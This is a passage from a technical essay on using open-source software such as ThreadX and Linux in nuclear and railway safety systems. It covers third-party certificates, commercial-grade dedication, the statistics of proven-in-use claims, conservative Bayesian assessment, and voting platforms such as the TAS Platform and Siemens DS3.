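Outsiders have trouble judging such assessments because they often see only the certificate. exida acknowledges in *Qualification and Certification of Open Source Software* that certificates alone have largely replaced published assessment reports. When Codethink announced its assessment, Derek Jones complained on a mailing list for safety specialists that exida's other assessments were impenetrable. Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, replied that they clearly meant a device was suitable for a safety function with specific requirements.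 That reading works well for a pressure switch but less well for an operating system, which has no safety function until somebody builds an application on it.

Elektrobit, a supplier of car software, also reports a positive technical assessment of its Linux product up to SIL 2, according to Just Auto. The assessment treats the product as a "safety element out of context", meaning that Elektrobit developed it without a particular vehicle in mind and wrote down assumptions about its future use. Integrators must check whether those assumptions hold for their own system. Ahmann, who chairs ELISA's technical steering committee, objects to the term because developers always assume some context.

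**Zephyr** is a real-time operating system. Unlike ThreadX, it has been developed by an open community with certification in mind from early on. Ahmann writes that the project records requirements, links them to the code and checks the code against MISRA, a set of rules for safer C programs. The project intends to take selected parts of the code through Route 3S. This is more realistic than certifying everything, because many contributors write features for products that have nothing to do with safety. If Zephyr obtains a certificate, integrators will have to keep their safety functions within the certified parts or justify anything else they use.

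Sometimes a certificate does not cover the use a customer intends. Ahmann gives the example of Qt Safe Renderer, which draws warning symbols on a screen. Its certificate covers it as product software under the car standard ISO 26262, but for the other standards listed, the certificate refers to tool qualification, which is for software that helps to build or check a product. A railway supplier who wants to run the renderer in a driver's display would need to know whether the certificate supports its use as product software or only as a tool.

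### What a certificate is worth to a nuclear licensee

Chapter 1.17 of the nuclear common position deals with third-party certificates. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says that a certificate is not a safety demonstration, because it is not specific to the plant or the application, but that it can provide useful evidence. It sets several conditions:

- The certificate must define its scope, including functions, interfaces, hardware and software versions, environmental limits and assumptions.
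- The licensee must identify every difference between what the assessor examined and what the plant will use, and justify relying on the certificate despite them.
- The licensee and the regulator must be able to see enough of the assessment to judge how thorough it was, for example by reading the detailed report.
- If the certificate declares compliance with a standard, that standard must be up to date and suit the application and its importance to safety.
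- The licensee must be competent to reach its own view of the evidence.

Anyone who commissions a certificate must also agree with the certifier beforehand on how much detail it will disclose. This is sensible because a licensee who has already paid has little to bargain with if the report turns out to be confidential.

A ThreadX certificate would meet some of these conditions because it names exact versions and an established assessor. For a category A function, however, the licensee would have to explain how an assessment against IEC 61508 and EN 50128 supports a design that regulators judge mainly against IEC 60880. The licensee would also need the detailed report and evidence that the original developers followed suitable practices, as chapter 1.4 requires.

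According to the common position, one benefit of certification is that a manufacturer that will not show its source code to every customer may agree to show it once to a certifier. This benefit is smaller for open-source code because licensees can examine the code themselves. They may still need the certifier to gain access to old development records, if anyone kept them.

A certificate also does not protect against common-cause failure. The Eclipse Foundation counts more than 12 billion deployments of the ThreadX operating system. A licensee might buy pressure transmitters from two manufacturers so that one design error cannot disable both, then find that both run the same operating system. The transmitters would not be independent, even though the operating system is certified.

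American aviation has a clearer format for reusable components. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022), a study for the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration accepts a "reusable software component". The supplier documents which objectives of the aviation software standard DO-178C the component already meets, how its use is restricted and what the user still has to do. The next aircraft project can then concentrate on the remaining work.

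### American commercial-grade dedication

In the United States, a nuclear licensee can buy a product that its maker did not develop under nuclear quality rules and put it through commercial-grade dedication. The manufacturer, the licensee or a third party may do the dedication, but whoever does it must have a quality programme that meets the NRC's requirements. Guerra and colleagues describe two main stages of dedication. A pressure transmitter that contains ThreadX can illustrate them.

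The first is a technical evaluation. Engineers identify the transmitter's safety function and its critical characteristics, the properties they must verify to have reasonable assurance that it will work, and set an acceptance criterion for each characteristic. Physical characteristics might include dimensions and materials, and performance characteristics might include accuracy and response time. Products with software have a third group, dependability, which is where ThreadX matters most. This group covers the development process, design, testing and operating experience.

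The second stage is acceptance. The engineers verify each critical characteristic by one or more of four methods, and the rules restrict how they may combine them:

- **Special tests and inspections.** They test or analyse the product itself. Public source code makes analysis easier.
- **Commercial-grade survey.** They assess the supplier's quality programme. With open-source code, they first have to establish whose programme that is. The transmitter's manufacturer is often the best candidate, because it chose the version and built it into the product.
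- **Source verification.** They inspect or witness work at the supplier while it is in progress. This is too late for code that somebody finished years ago, but they could still witness new tests.
- **Performance records.** They examine how the product and its supplier have performed in the past.

A third-party certificate was not among these methods when Guerra and colleagues wrote in July 2022. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an American industry association, proposed in its guidance NEI 17-06 that a SIL certificate and safety manual from a suitable certifier should be enough to verify the dependability characteristics. The transmitter could then go through much the same dedication as one without software. The NRC largely endorsed the guidance later in 2022, in Regulatory Guide 1.250.

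Under NEI 17-06, this trust depends on a recognised accreditation body having approved the certifier, and on representatives of the US nuclear industry regularly observing how that body works. The licensee does not have to assess the certifier again, which avoids a great deal of repeated work. However, observing accreditors checks the general competence of certifiers and may not reveal a mistake in a particular assessment. A competent independent assessor made such a mistake on the Cambrian line, accepting a railway's comments on a document as proof of an assessment that did not exist.

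The certificate must also be for the device itself. The Electric Power Research Institute examined a SIL-certified device in the research behind NEI 17-06, and a certificate for ThreadX alone does not make a transmitter that contains it SIL-certified. The manufacturer can use the ThreadX certificate when applying to have the transmitter certified, and the dedicating engineers can use the underlying test results as evidence.

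### Differences between countries

Guerra and colleagues compared how six countries use SIL certificates for commercial digital equipment. They concentrated on field devices such as sensors and relays, so their findings apply only indirectly to operating systems.

| Country | Role of a SIL certificate in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Finland | With a safety manual, usually enough to support the case for commercial devices in safety-related uses; critical uses also require an assessment of the supplier |
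| Sweden | No formal role at the plant consulted, but certified products tend to have better documents |
| United Kingdom | Can support the case, but is neither necessary nor sufficient |
| United States | No role in established dedication practice; NEI 17-06 under discussion |
| France | Can support simple devices in any safety class, combined with an audit of the designer |
| Canada | Can support an assessment against the national standard, with further work for each application |

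The French rules are the most specific. They require SIL 1 for the lowest of three safety classes and SIL 3 for the highest. The certificate must name the exact version of the device. An audit then checks at least the development lifecycle and the software architecture. If the manufacturer modifies the device, the certificate must be updated, but an analysis showing that the change is not fundamental can replace a new audit.

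The countries also disagree about what makes a good certificate, so equally good assessments can have different value in different countries. France does not accept certificates based on the "proven in use" route, and the International Atomic Energy Agency prefers those based on the product's development process. The Swedish plant's experts would find a certificate based on operating experience more useful, because their own justification relies most on such experience.

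No country or industry studied relied on a certificate without reviewing either the assessment or the certifier, and most also required further work. Even Finland's relatively lenient practice depends on the devices being simple, and engineers there test them as complete units. A general-purpose operating system is much harder to test that way.

### MOOSE and the software that analyses reactors

Open-source code is already established in another kind of nuclear software, simulation tools. MOOSE (Multiphysics Object-Oriented Simulation Environment) is a framework for simulating physical processes that affect one another, such as heat, stress and fluid flow in a reactor. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory develops it in public and maintains it under a quality programme based on NQA-1, the American nuclear quality-assurance standard.

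The project records requirements in the same files as its tests, and links each one to the design description and to the discussion that led to the change. The documentation tools turn these entries into traceability reports. Outsiders can propose changes, but these must pass review and automated tests before they enter the official version. A public project can therefore keep much of the process evidence that many open-source libraries lack, at least when an institution pays people to maintain it.

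This does not qualify MOOSE to trip a reactor. Engineers use analysis software such as MOOSE to work out, for example, how hot the fuel becomes after a pump fails and how soon the protection system has to respond. They can compare the answer with experiments, run a second program and add a safety margin before anyone relies on it. A trip computer has to produce the right output within a fraction of a second, on its own hardware, and nobody can check the answer before the control rods fall. The hardest question for MOOSE is usually whether its equations and data represent the real reactor well enough, while timing, hardware faults and unexpected inputs also matter for a trip program.

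Mistakes in analysis can still be dangerous. If a simulation overestimates how much heat the fuel can withstand, engineers may set the trip limit too high, and all four divisions of the protection system will then apply the same wrong limit even if their software has no faults. In the safety case, MOOSE would provide evidence that the limit is right, whereas a ThreadX certificate could only help show that a computer applies the limit correctly. Each use of MOOSE also needs its own validation, because a model that predicts temperatures well in one type of fuel may be wrong for another.

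## What years of use can prove

Reconstructing evidence for Route 3S takes years, and certificates cover only a few versions. The wide use of popular open-source software seems to offer a shortcut. If a billion devices run Linux without trouble, perhaps nobody needs to reconstruct its design records.

Assessors often hear this argument. In *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a 2024 discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, one contributor says that clients of a colleague at exida would cite millions or billions of hours of use, look up a table in part 7 of IEC 61508 and conclude that an operating system was good enough for SIL 2, 3 or even 4. The contributor calls the argument "rotten and naive" and says the colleague wanted the IEC to delete the annex containing the table. The arithmetic behind the argument is standard, and the first problem is the hours that people put into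 it.

### How much failure-free use is enough

The calculation behind the Sizewell B tests works for any level of confidence C. The chance of n successes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be no more than 1 − C, which gives the number of demands:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence, the required number of demands is −4.605 divided by −0.000100005, or about 46,000. At 95% confidence, about 30,000 are enough.

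For software that runs continuously, the chance of surviving t hours at a constant failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt). The same reasoning gives:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given hourly limit requires a number of failure-free hours equal to about 3 divided by that limit. The limit for ETCS on-board equipment is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so it needs about 3 billion hours.

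| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for one machine | Time for a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 4 months |

The last column shows why the argument is appealing. If one failure occurs during the period, the requirement for 10⁻⁹ rises from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours, which a large fleet could also supply.

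The result also depends on the confidence level. ELISA notes that the car standard ISO 26262 requires at least 12 million hours at its lowest integrity level, where the failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. That many hours gives only about 70% confidence by the formula above.

### Which assumptions Linux meets

Linux easily has enough hours of use, but the formulas also assume that all the hours come from the same version in the same configuration, that the inputs resemble those of the new use, and that somebody notices and reports every failure.

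Installed systems run many different versions of the kernel. Its developers publish a new main version every two to three months and corrections in between, and each change creates a slightly different program. A project can reduce this problem by choosing one long-supported version that many others use, but it can then count only the hours that version has been in use.

Configuration is harder to match, because whoever builds a kernel chooses among thousands of options, and the choice of processor and drivers determines much of the code that runs. A billion hours of use on phones do not test a driver that only the train's computer uses.

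Test inputs need to represent actual use even when the program is identical. Suppose a reactor trip system passes 46,000 tests, supporting a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, and 460 of those tests simulate a loss of feedwater. For that accident alone, the tests support a failure probability of only 10⁻². If most real demands at the plant are losses of feedwater, the tests no longer support the claim of 10⁻⁴. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, shows how to adjust the bound when actual use differs from the tests.

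In the mailing-list discussion, the contributor gives Heartbleed as an open-source example. Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, and OpenSSL did not check the stated length. Legitimate programs stated it correctly, so the fault did no visible harm in normal use. An attacker who overstated the length received whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords. The contributor argues that normal use alone would very probably never have revealed the fault.

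Linux's record is weakest on failure reporting. When a phone freezes, its owner restarts it and tells nobody. If a task finishes 50 milliseconds late, the owner doesn't notice, although the same delay might matter in a train's braking computer. If users report one failure in a hundred, three billion hours without a report would support a claim of about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, not 10⁻⁹. In fact the kernel has a long public record of faults, so an assessor would first have to decide which of them could affect the planned use. Nobody logs how many hours each version ran in each configuration either, so the assessor couldn't calculate a failure rate from those faults.

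The formulas also assume that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this. One failure can corrupt a program's internal data and make the next more likely, or a physical process can stay in conditions that the software handles badly. The assumption is easier to defend for a protection system that rarely has to act and resets between demands than for an operating system that runs for months. Salako and Zhao also warn, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

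Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, concludes that no useful statistical method exists for evaluating software like the Linux kernel. That seems right for the kernel as a whole. Ladkin adds that Linux is therefore unusable in safety applications, since it wasn't developed to a safety standard either. This goes too far, because Route 3S exists for software developed without one.

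A narrower claim is easier to prove. ELISA points out that only a system's safety requirements determine which operating-system functions need testing. A supplier could therefore measure the reliability of the few kernel functions its safety program calls, on its own hardware, instead of trying to establish the reliability of Linux as a whole.

### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot demonstrate the most demanding reliability figures by testing alone. The first, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, starts with an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t).

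After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of running a billion more.

Finding and correcting faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, total running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimate had risen to only 1,054 units. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault may be tolerable, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about once every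 five years.

A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about 200 times a year across a million machines, and if users report it, developers can correct it. Long use can therefore improve popular software even when it cannot show how good the software is. But a correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in the corrected version except by running it for a long time.

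They find similar limits in other evidence. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten excellent programs out of ten. With no prior knowledge of the method, the estimated probability that the eleventh will also be excellent is 11/12, or 92%. That is encouraging, but far from the near-certainty needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. The estimate also assumes that the eleventh program resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

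Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Using several differently written programs does not avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

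A billion Linux devices would accumulate those 10 billion hours in ten hours. An installed base that large removes the practical obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, but the hours count only if they meet the formula's other assumptions.

Butler and Finelli also identify an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. They doubt that real systems with rare inputs can be tested so quickly, and at Sizewell B one test took five minutes. Still, a reactor trip system has to act only a few times a year at most, which helps explain why statistical testing suits it better than it suits a computer that supervises a moving train.

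Some readers took the 1993 papers to mean that nobody can support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set such a limit, since it depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computers now make it feasible to run far more simulated tests. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. Even a billion passes prove very little if the judging program contains the same misunderstanding as the program under test.

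The standards have not resolved this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate SIL 4 software, although according to another part of the standard, such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Counting what the assessor already knows

The formula for n is the same for a carefully verified program and a hastily written one. Bayesian statistics can account for the difference. The assessor states how probable various failure rates are before testing, then updates those probabilities with the results. But a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence for all of them.

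*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious version, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor has examined a small trip program and is 90% confident that its failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵. The plant needs 99% confidence that it is no higher than 10⁻⁴. Under the theorem that Salako and Zhao set out, the calculation goes like this:

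1. The worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where a program is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch.
2. The odds that the program is acceptable are 9 to 1 before testing. They need to be 99 to 1, so the tests must multiply them by 11.
3. Each success multiplies the odds by (1 − 10⁻⁵) / (1 − 10⁻⁴), or about 1.00009.
4. The number of successes needed is ln 11 / ln 1.00009, or about 26,600.

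At five minutes a test, this takes 93 days instead of the 160 days for 46,000 tests. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51,000 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
| 99% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs more tests than the simple formula requires. One who starts with 99% needs none, so an overconfident assessor could use the method to justify skipping the tests. The method makes the assessor's starting confidence explicit but provides no evidence for it.

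*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more successful operation a cautious assessment requires when the initial evidence is weak. One conventional calculation starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. Under it, 4,602 successes give about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. A conservative calculation that keeps only a few features of the same starting belief requires 46,861 successes for the same chance. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With some starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

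Assessors can also start from the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find that if this probability is 50%, a program that has run without failure for a year has at least an 80% chance of getting through another year of similar use. The observer in the 1993 model, who had no prior knowledge, could expect only a 50% chance. For predictions further ahead, the guaranteed minimum falls towards the initial 50%, because the observed year counts for less.

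This approach suits small programs that people can examine almost completely, such as the 300-line checksum library. Its exhaustive test gives a concrete reason to think it might be free of faults. There is no comparable reason to think this of a Linux kernel in which people keep finding new faults. However, only faults that could violate the system's safety requirements count, so an assessor might find such a reason for a few of the kernel's functions.

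Researchers have extended the method to software that changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that applies evidence from an old version to a new one, if the assessor can justify some confidence that the change was an improvement. It also cites a plan to deploy vehicles in stages, so that few people face the risk while confidence is still low. Reactors can make less use of staged deployment, because even the first plant needs a working trip system on its first day.

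### What nuclear regulators accept

The common position treats statistical testing as useful supporting evidence, and the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends it where practicable. Chapter 1.13 gives a figure of about 50,000 failure-free tests to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence. The usual assumptions about the tests apply, and engineers who generate the tests with a plant simulation have to validate the simulation too.

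If a licensee uses numerical targets, it must define the reliability it expects from each piece of running software, including the operating system and libraries, and show that each meets its target. An open-source library therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, even if the figure for the whole system is good. The licensee must also calculate how the plant's risk would change if a target turned out to be wrong.

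Under Chapter 1.14, which the Task Force revised in 2026, operating experience alone is never enough, even for a safety related system. A licensee can claim the same kind of credit for it as for tests at the factory or on site, but cannot use it as evidence that the design is good. The licensee must show that the functions and the inputs, including their ranges and rates, are the same as in the earlier installations. If it uses only part of a package, it must also show that the data apply to that part and that the rest cannot affect safety.

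Experience from outside safety applications generally earns no credit unless it meets very stringent conditions. This excludes most of Linux's hours on phones and servers. The Task Force wants records that include:

- every fault, anomaly and failure found, how serious its effects were, and what people did about it;
- malfunctions in other applications of the same software;
- the exact version and configuration, the operating conditions and the pattern of inputs;
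- separate figures for different operating modes, such as full power and shutdown, where these apply;
- for a reliability calculation, the time of each event, the repair time, and the load on the processor and data links.

The licensee must also show that the records omit no fault significant to safety. Operators usually record only disturbances, but the Task Force points out that records of correct performance can be useful too. Without them, nobody can distinguish a system that worked perfectly from one that never had to act.

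A public fault tracker meets part of the first requirement well, since it often shows how developers diagnosed and corrected a fault. The rest has to come from users who know their own equipment. A railway with 500 identical on-board computers could keep one version of Linux unchanged and log every hour and every anomaly. If each computer ran 6,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 3 million hours annually. One year without a dangerous failure would support a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is the least demanding end of SIL 2. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁷ would take ten years, and 10⁻⁸, where SIL 4 begins, would take a century. These figures fit the IEC's decision to limit its "proven in use" route to SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the railway installed a new kernel in the fourth year, it would have to start counting again or justify carrying over the old hours.

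## Running safety functions on an operating system that is not trusted

Operating hours cannot justify using Linux at SIL 4, and the published assessments of it stop at SIL 2 or 3. Railway suppliers can still run SIL 4 functions on Linux by assuming that it may fail and placing software above it that detects the failure before a wrong output reaches a signal or a train. A long-established example is the TAS Platform, which Thales developed and Hitachi now supplies.

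### How the TAS Platform works

In the platform, a layer of safety middleware separates the application from the hardware and operating system. Gerstinger and colleagues, who worked on the platform at Thales, call this middleware the decisive element that makes the platform suitable for safety-critical use. They wanted to be able to change processors and operating systems without compromising the platform's safety integrity.

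In the two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, three computers run the same application. Suppose an interlocking receives a report that track section 12 is occupied:

1. The middleware shares the report among the computers, so that all three work from the same data. Otherwise, a faulty computer could tell one neighbour that the section is occupied and the other that it is clear.
2. Each copy of the application processes the report and decides, for example, to hold a signal at danger.
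3. Each copy puts its decision into a voted message queue, where the middleware compares the three.
4. If at least two agree, the middleware passes the decision on. It isolates a computer that disagrees with the other two.

The comparison works only if healthy copies always produce the same output. If each copy read its own computer's clock, one might treat a message as expired a millisecond before the others did, and the middleware would isolate a healthy computer. The platform therefore gives safety applications access to only a limited part of the operating system, which also leaves the supplier fewer operating-system functions to analyse.

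A background task continuously tests the processor, memory, buses, clocks and disks. Voting protects against one faulty computer, so the tests need to find a hidden fault before a second computer develops one. Suppose each computer develops a hidden fault once in 100,000 hours on average. If the tests find every fault within an hour, two computers will be faulty at the same time about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If only a yearly inspection finds them, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 2,000 times the limit for ETCS on-board equipment.

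The platform also has a two-out-of-two (2oo2) form, in which both computers must agree. It is as safe as 2oo3, according to Gerstinger and colleagues, but it stops more often because nobody can tell which computer is right when they disagree. If each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during some period, a 2oo2 system has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of stopping. A 2oo3 system keeps running after one failure, so its chance of stopping is only about 3 in a million.

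A third form uses a single computer, which runs the application and a second version produced from it by fixed diversification rules. The second version might store every number in inverted form, so that a stuck memory bit would change the two results differently. This helps against hardware faults but not against a mistake in the interlocking logic, because the second version has the same mistake.

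### The arithmetic of voting

If each of three channels fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, this is about three in a million, more than 300 times lower than for a single channel. The chance of a wrong majority is lower still, because two failed channels must give the same wrong answer to produce one. If they give different answers, there is no majority and the system can stop safely.

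The figure depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure by assuming that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called the beta factor, affects all the channels at once. If that share is 5%, common-cause failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and the remaining 95% of failures add less than three in a million.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that at least two channels fail, per million |
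|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 53 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

At 5%, about 95% of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, and adding a fourth or fifth computer would not remove that share. Identical code with a systematic fault belongs in the last row, where the vote gives no protection.

### What the supplier has to show about Linux

The version of the TAS Platform that Gerstinger and colleagues described ran on a microkernel, an operating system with a very small core. They planned to move the next generation to a Linux kernel for its hardware support and real-time performance. Hitachi Rail lists "Linux-based generations" in its history of the platform, followed by virtualisation and SIL 4 operation on clusters of ordinary commercial computers.

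With this architecture, a supplier has to show that the middleware and the application meet SIL 4, and that together they detect every credible way Linux could corrupt, lose, delay or repeat safety data. The supplier does not have to show that Linux itself meets SIL 4. This approach fits the railway software standard's rules for pre-existing software at SIL 3 and 4, and the middleware provides much of the protection those rules require.

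Many kernel faults depend on the exact timing of events or the contents of memory, which differ slightly between computers. Such a fault will usually affect only one of the three computers, and the other two will outvote it. Other faults will affect all three. For example, if the kernel keeps time in a 32-bit counter that increases 100 times a second, the counter will overflow after 497 days, and computers that started together will reach the overflow together.

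If the overflow makes them all freeze, the signals go to danger and the trains stop, which is expensive but normally safe. The danger arises if all three clocks stop while the programs keep running. An old message reporting a clear track would then never expire, and all three copies would accept it. The supplier needs a defence that does not depend on the kernel's clock, such as a separate hardware timer, and evidence that it works.

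The middleware also runs on Linux, so the equipment that receives a message must be able to detect if Linux altered it after the vote, for instance by using a checksum and a sequence number that the middleware added. The supplier therefore still has to do a demanding analysis of how Linux can fail, even though Linux is "untrusted", and the analysis has to cover any new ways to fail that a new kernel version introduces.

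Nor does any of this help with mistakes in the application, which still has to go through the full SIL 4 process.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

One remedy is to have three teams write three different programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

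Six of the 27 versions never failed, and most of the others gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

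Their counts can also be used to calculate how majority voting would have performed. A randomly chosen version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theoretical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so even versions written by teams that never speak to each other tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of these, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, as in the earlier example. On the hard inputs, a vote among three versions fails with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 0.028. This makes 280 failures per million inputs overall,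 while the simple formula gives three.

The experiment used student programmers and one fairly small problem, so the factor of 19 is weak evidence of what a professional team would achieve on an interlocking. The experiment does show that programs can't be assumed to fail independently just because different people wrote them. A supplier that wants to multiply two programs' failure probabilities needs other evidence of independence, which is hard to get, as the previous section showed. A railway supplier may do better to spend the money for a second program on examining the first more thoroughly.

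### Siemens' DS3

Siemens Mobility chose to vary how a single program runs. In *The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (2021), Siemens product managers Steffens and Valvoda explain that the company's DS3 platform can run SIL 4 applications on ordinary multicore computers with Windows or Linux. Several copies of the application run on different processor cores, and a safe voter checks their outputs.

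The copies run inside what Siemens calls "coloured" code emulators. An emulator is a program that carries out the instructions of another computer. The DS3 emulators differ in how they do arithmetic, manage memory and test themselves, so a fault in the processor or the operating system is less likely to produce the same wrong result in two copies. Siemens is trying to reduce the common-cause share in the voting arithmetic for everything underneath the application.

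DS3 also has its own safe clock that starts each processing cycle, so the copies do not have to rely on the operating system for this. The part that distributes messages between components is not safety-relevant, because the communication protocol has its own safety mechanisms.

The first installation, the interlocking at Achau in Austria, has two computers, each running four copies of the application in 200-millisecond cycles. If a copy fails, DS3 stops it, restarts it and synchronises it with the others. The operating system is a hardened version of Windows that Siemens already used in SIL 2 control systems. Achau is therefore evidence for the architecture, but it provides no operating experience with Linux.

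Siemens began the research in 2013 with the certification company TÜV Rheinland. The interlocking application had evolved over more than 30 years, and DS3 was its third platform. Siemens moved it to DS3 unchanged, which simplified the assessment. The assessors could concentrate on the new platform, and engineers could run existing tests on the old and new platforms to show that the application behaved identically. On 14 November 2020, staff moved the network cables from the old computer to the new ones. After four days of restricted operation, the interlocking took over full responsibility for safety.

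About half a year later, Steffens and Valvoda reported that daily checks had found no irregularities. By the formula in the previous section, 4,400 hours without failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. SIL 4 requires a far lower rate, so confidence in DS3 has to come from its design and assessment.

### From the equipment room to the data centre

Railways would like to run many such applications on shared computers in a data centre. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail digitalisation programme led by Deutsche Bahn, studied this with several suppliers. Its *SIL4 Cloud* concludes that the approach is generally feasible, but that key challenges and important architectural decisions remain. A follow-up project, Cloud4Rail, is the programme's first trackside demonstration of such a platform, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Safe Computing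 Platforms*.

The shared computers would use a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. *The virtualisation of safety architectures in Control Command and Signalling* (Ansar and Wissmann, 2026) compares two ways of using a hypervisor safely. Ansar and Wissmann work for DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs the tracks and signalling.

| | Certified hypervisor | Uncertified hypervisor |
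|---|---|---|
| Where the protection sits | In several layers, including the hypervisor | In each supplier's safety layer above it |
| Separation between applications | Guaranteed in memory and time | Weaker; a failure may spread |
| Existing signalling applications | Need major redesign | Can move with little effort |
| Updating the hypervisor | Strict control and new test evidence | Less safety work, but still disciplined testing |
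| Main risk | Dependence on one vendor | A more complex safety layer |

DB InfraGO plans to pursue the option of an uncertified hypervisor with its industrial partners, because existing signalling applications would need less redesign. This option would also let railways use established open-source hypervisors. A certified hypervisor may suit equipment on trains that needs strict timing, or new suppliers that have no safety layer of their own.

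The uncertified option needs an extra component because a hypervisor hides the physical machine from the programs it runs. A safety layer designed for three separate computers might be running on three virtual ones that share a single processor, and its memory tests might never reach the memory chip they are meant to check. Ansar and Wissmann describe a component called Native Hardware Access, which passes critical hardware information directly to the safety layer. The supplier must include this component in the safety case, so part of the software near the "untrusted" layer must still be shown to be trustworthy.

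Sharing also widens the effect of a common-cause failure. A hypervisor fault that stops one interlocking leaves staff at one station to manage without it, but a fault that stops 20 leaves a whole region without signalling, and staff may have to move trains under manual procedures that offer less protection. This can happen even if the safety layer works perfectly. Cloud4Rail is still investigating common-cause failure and how well the applications can be isolated from one another.

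### Another company's program on the TAS Platform

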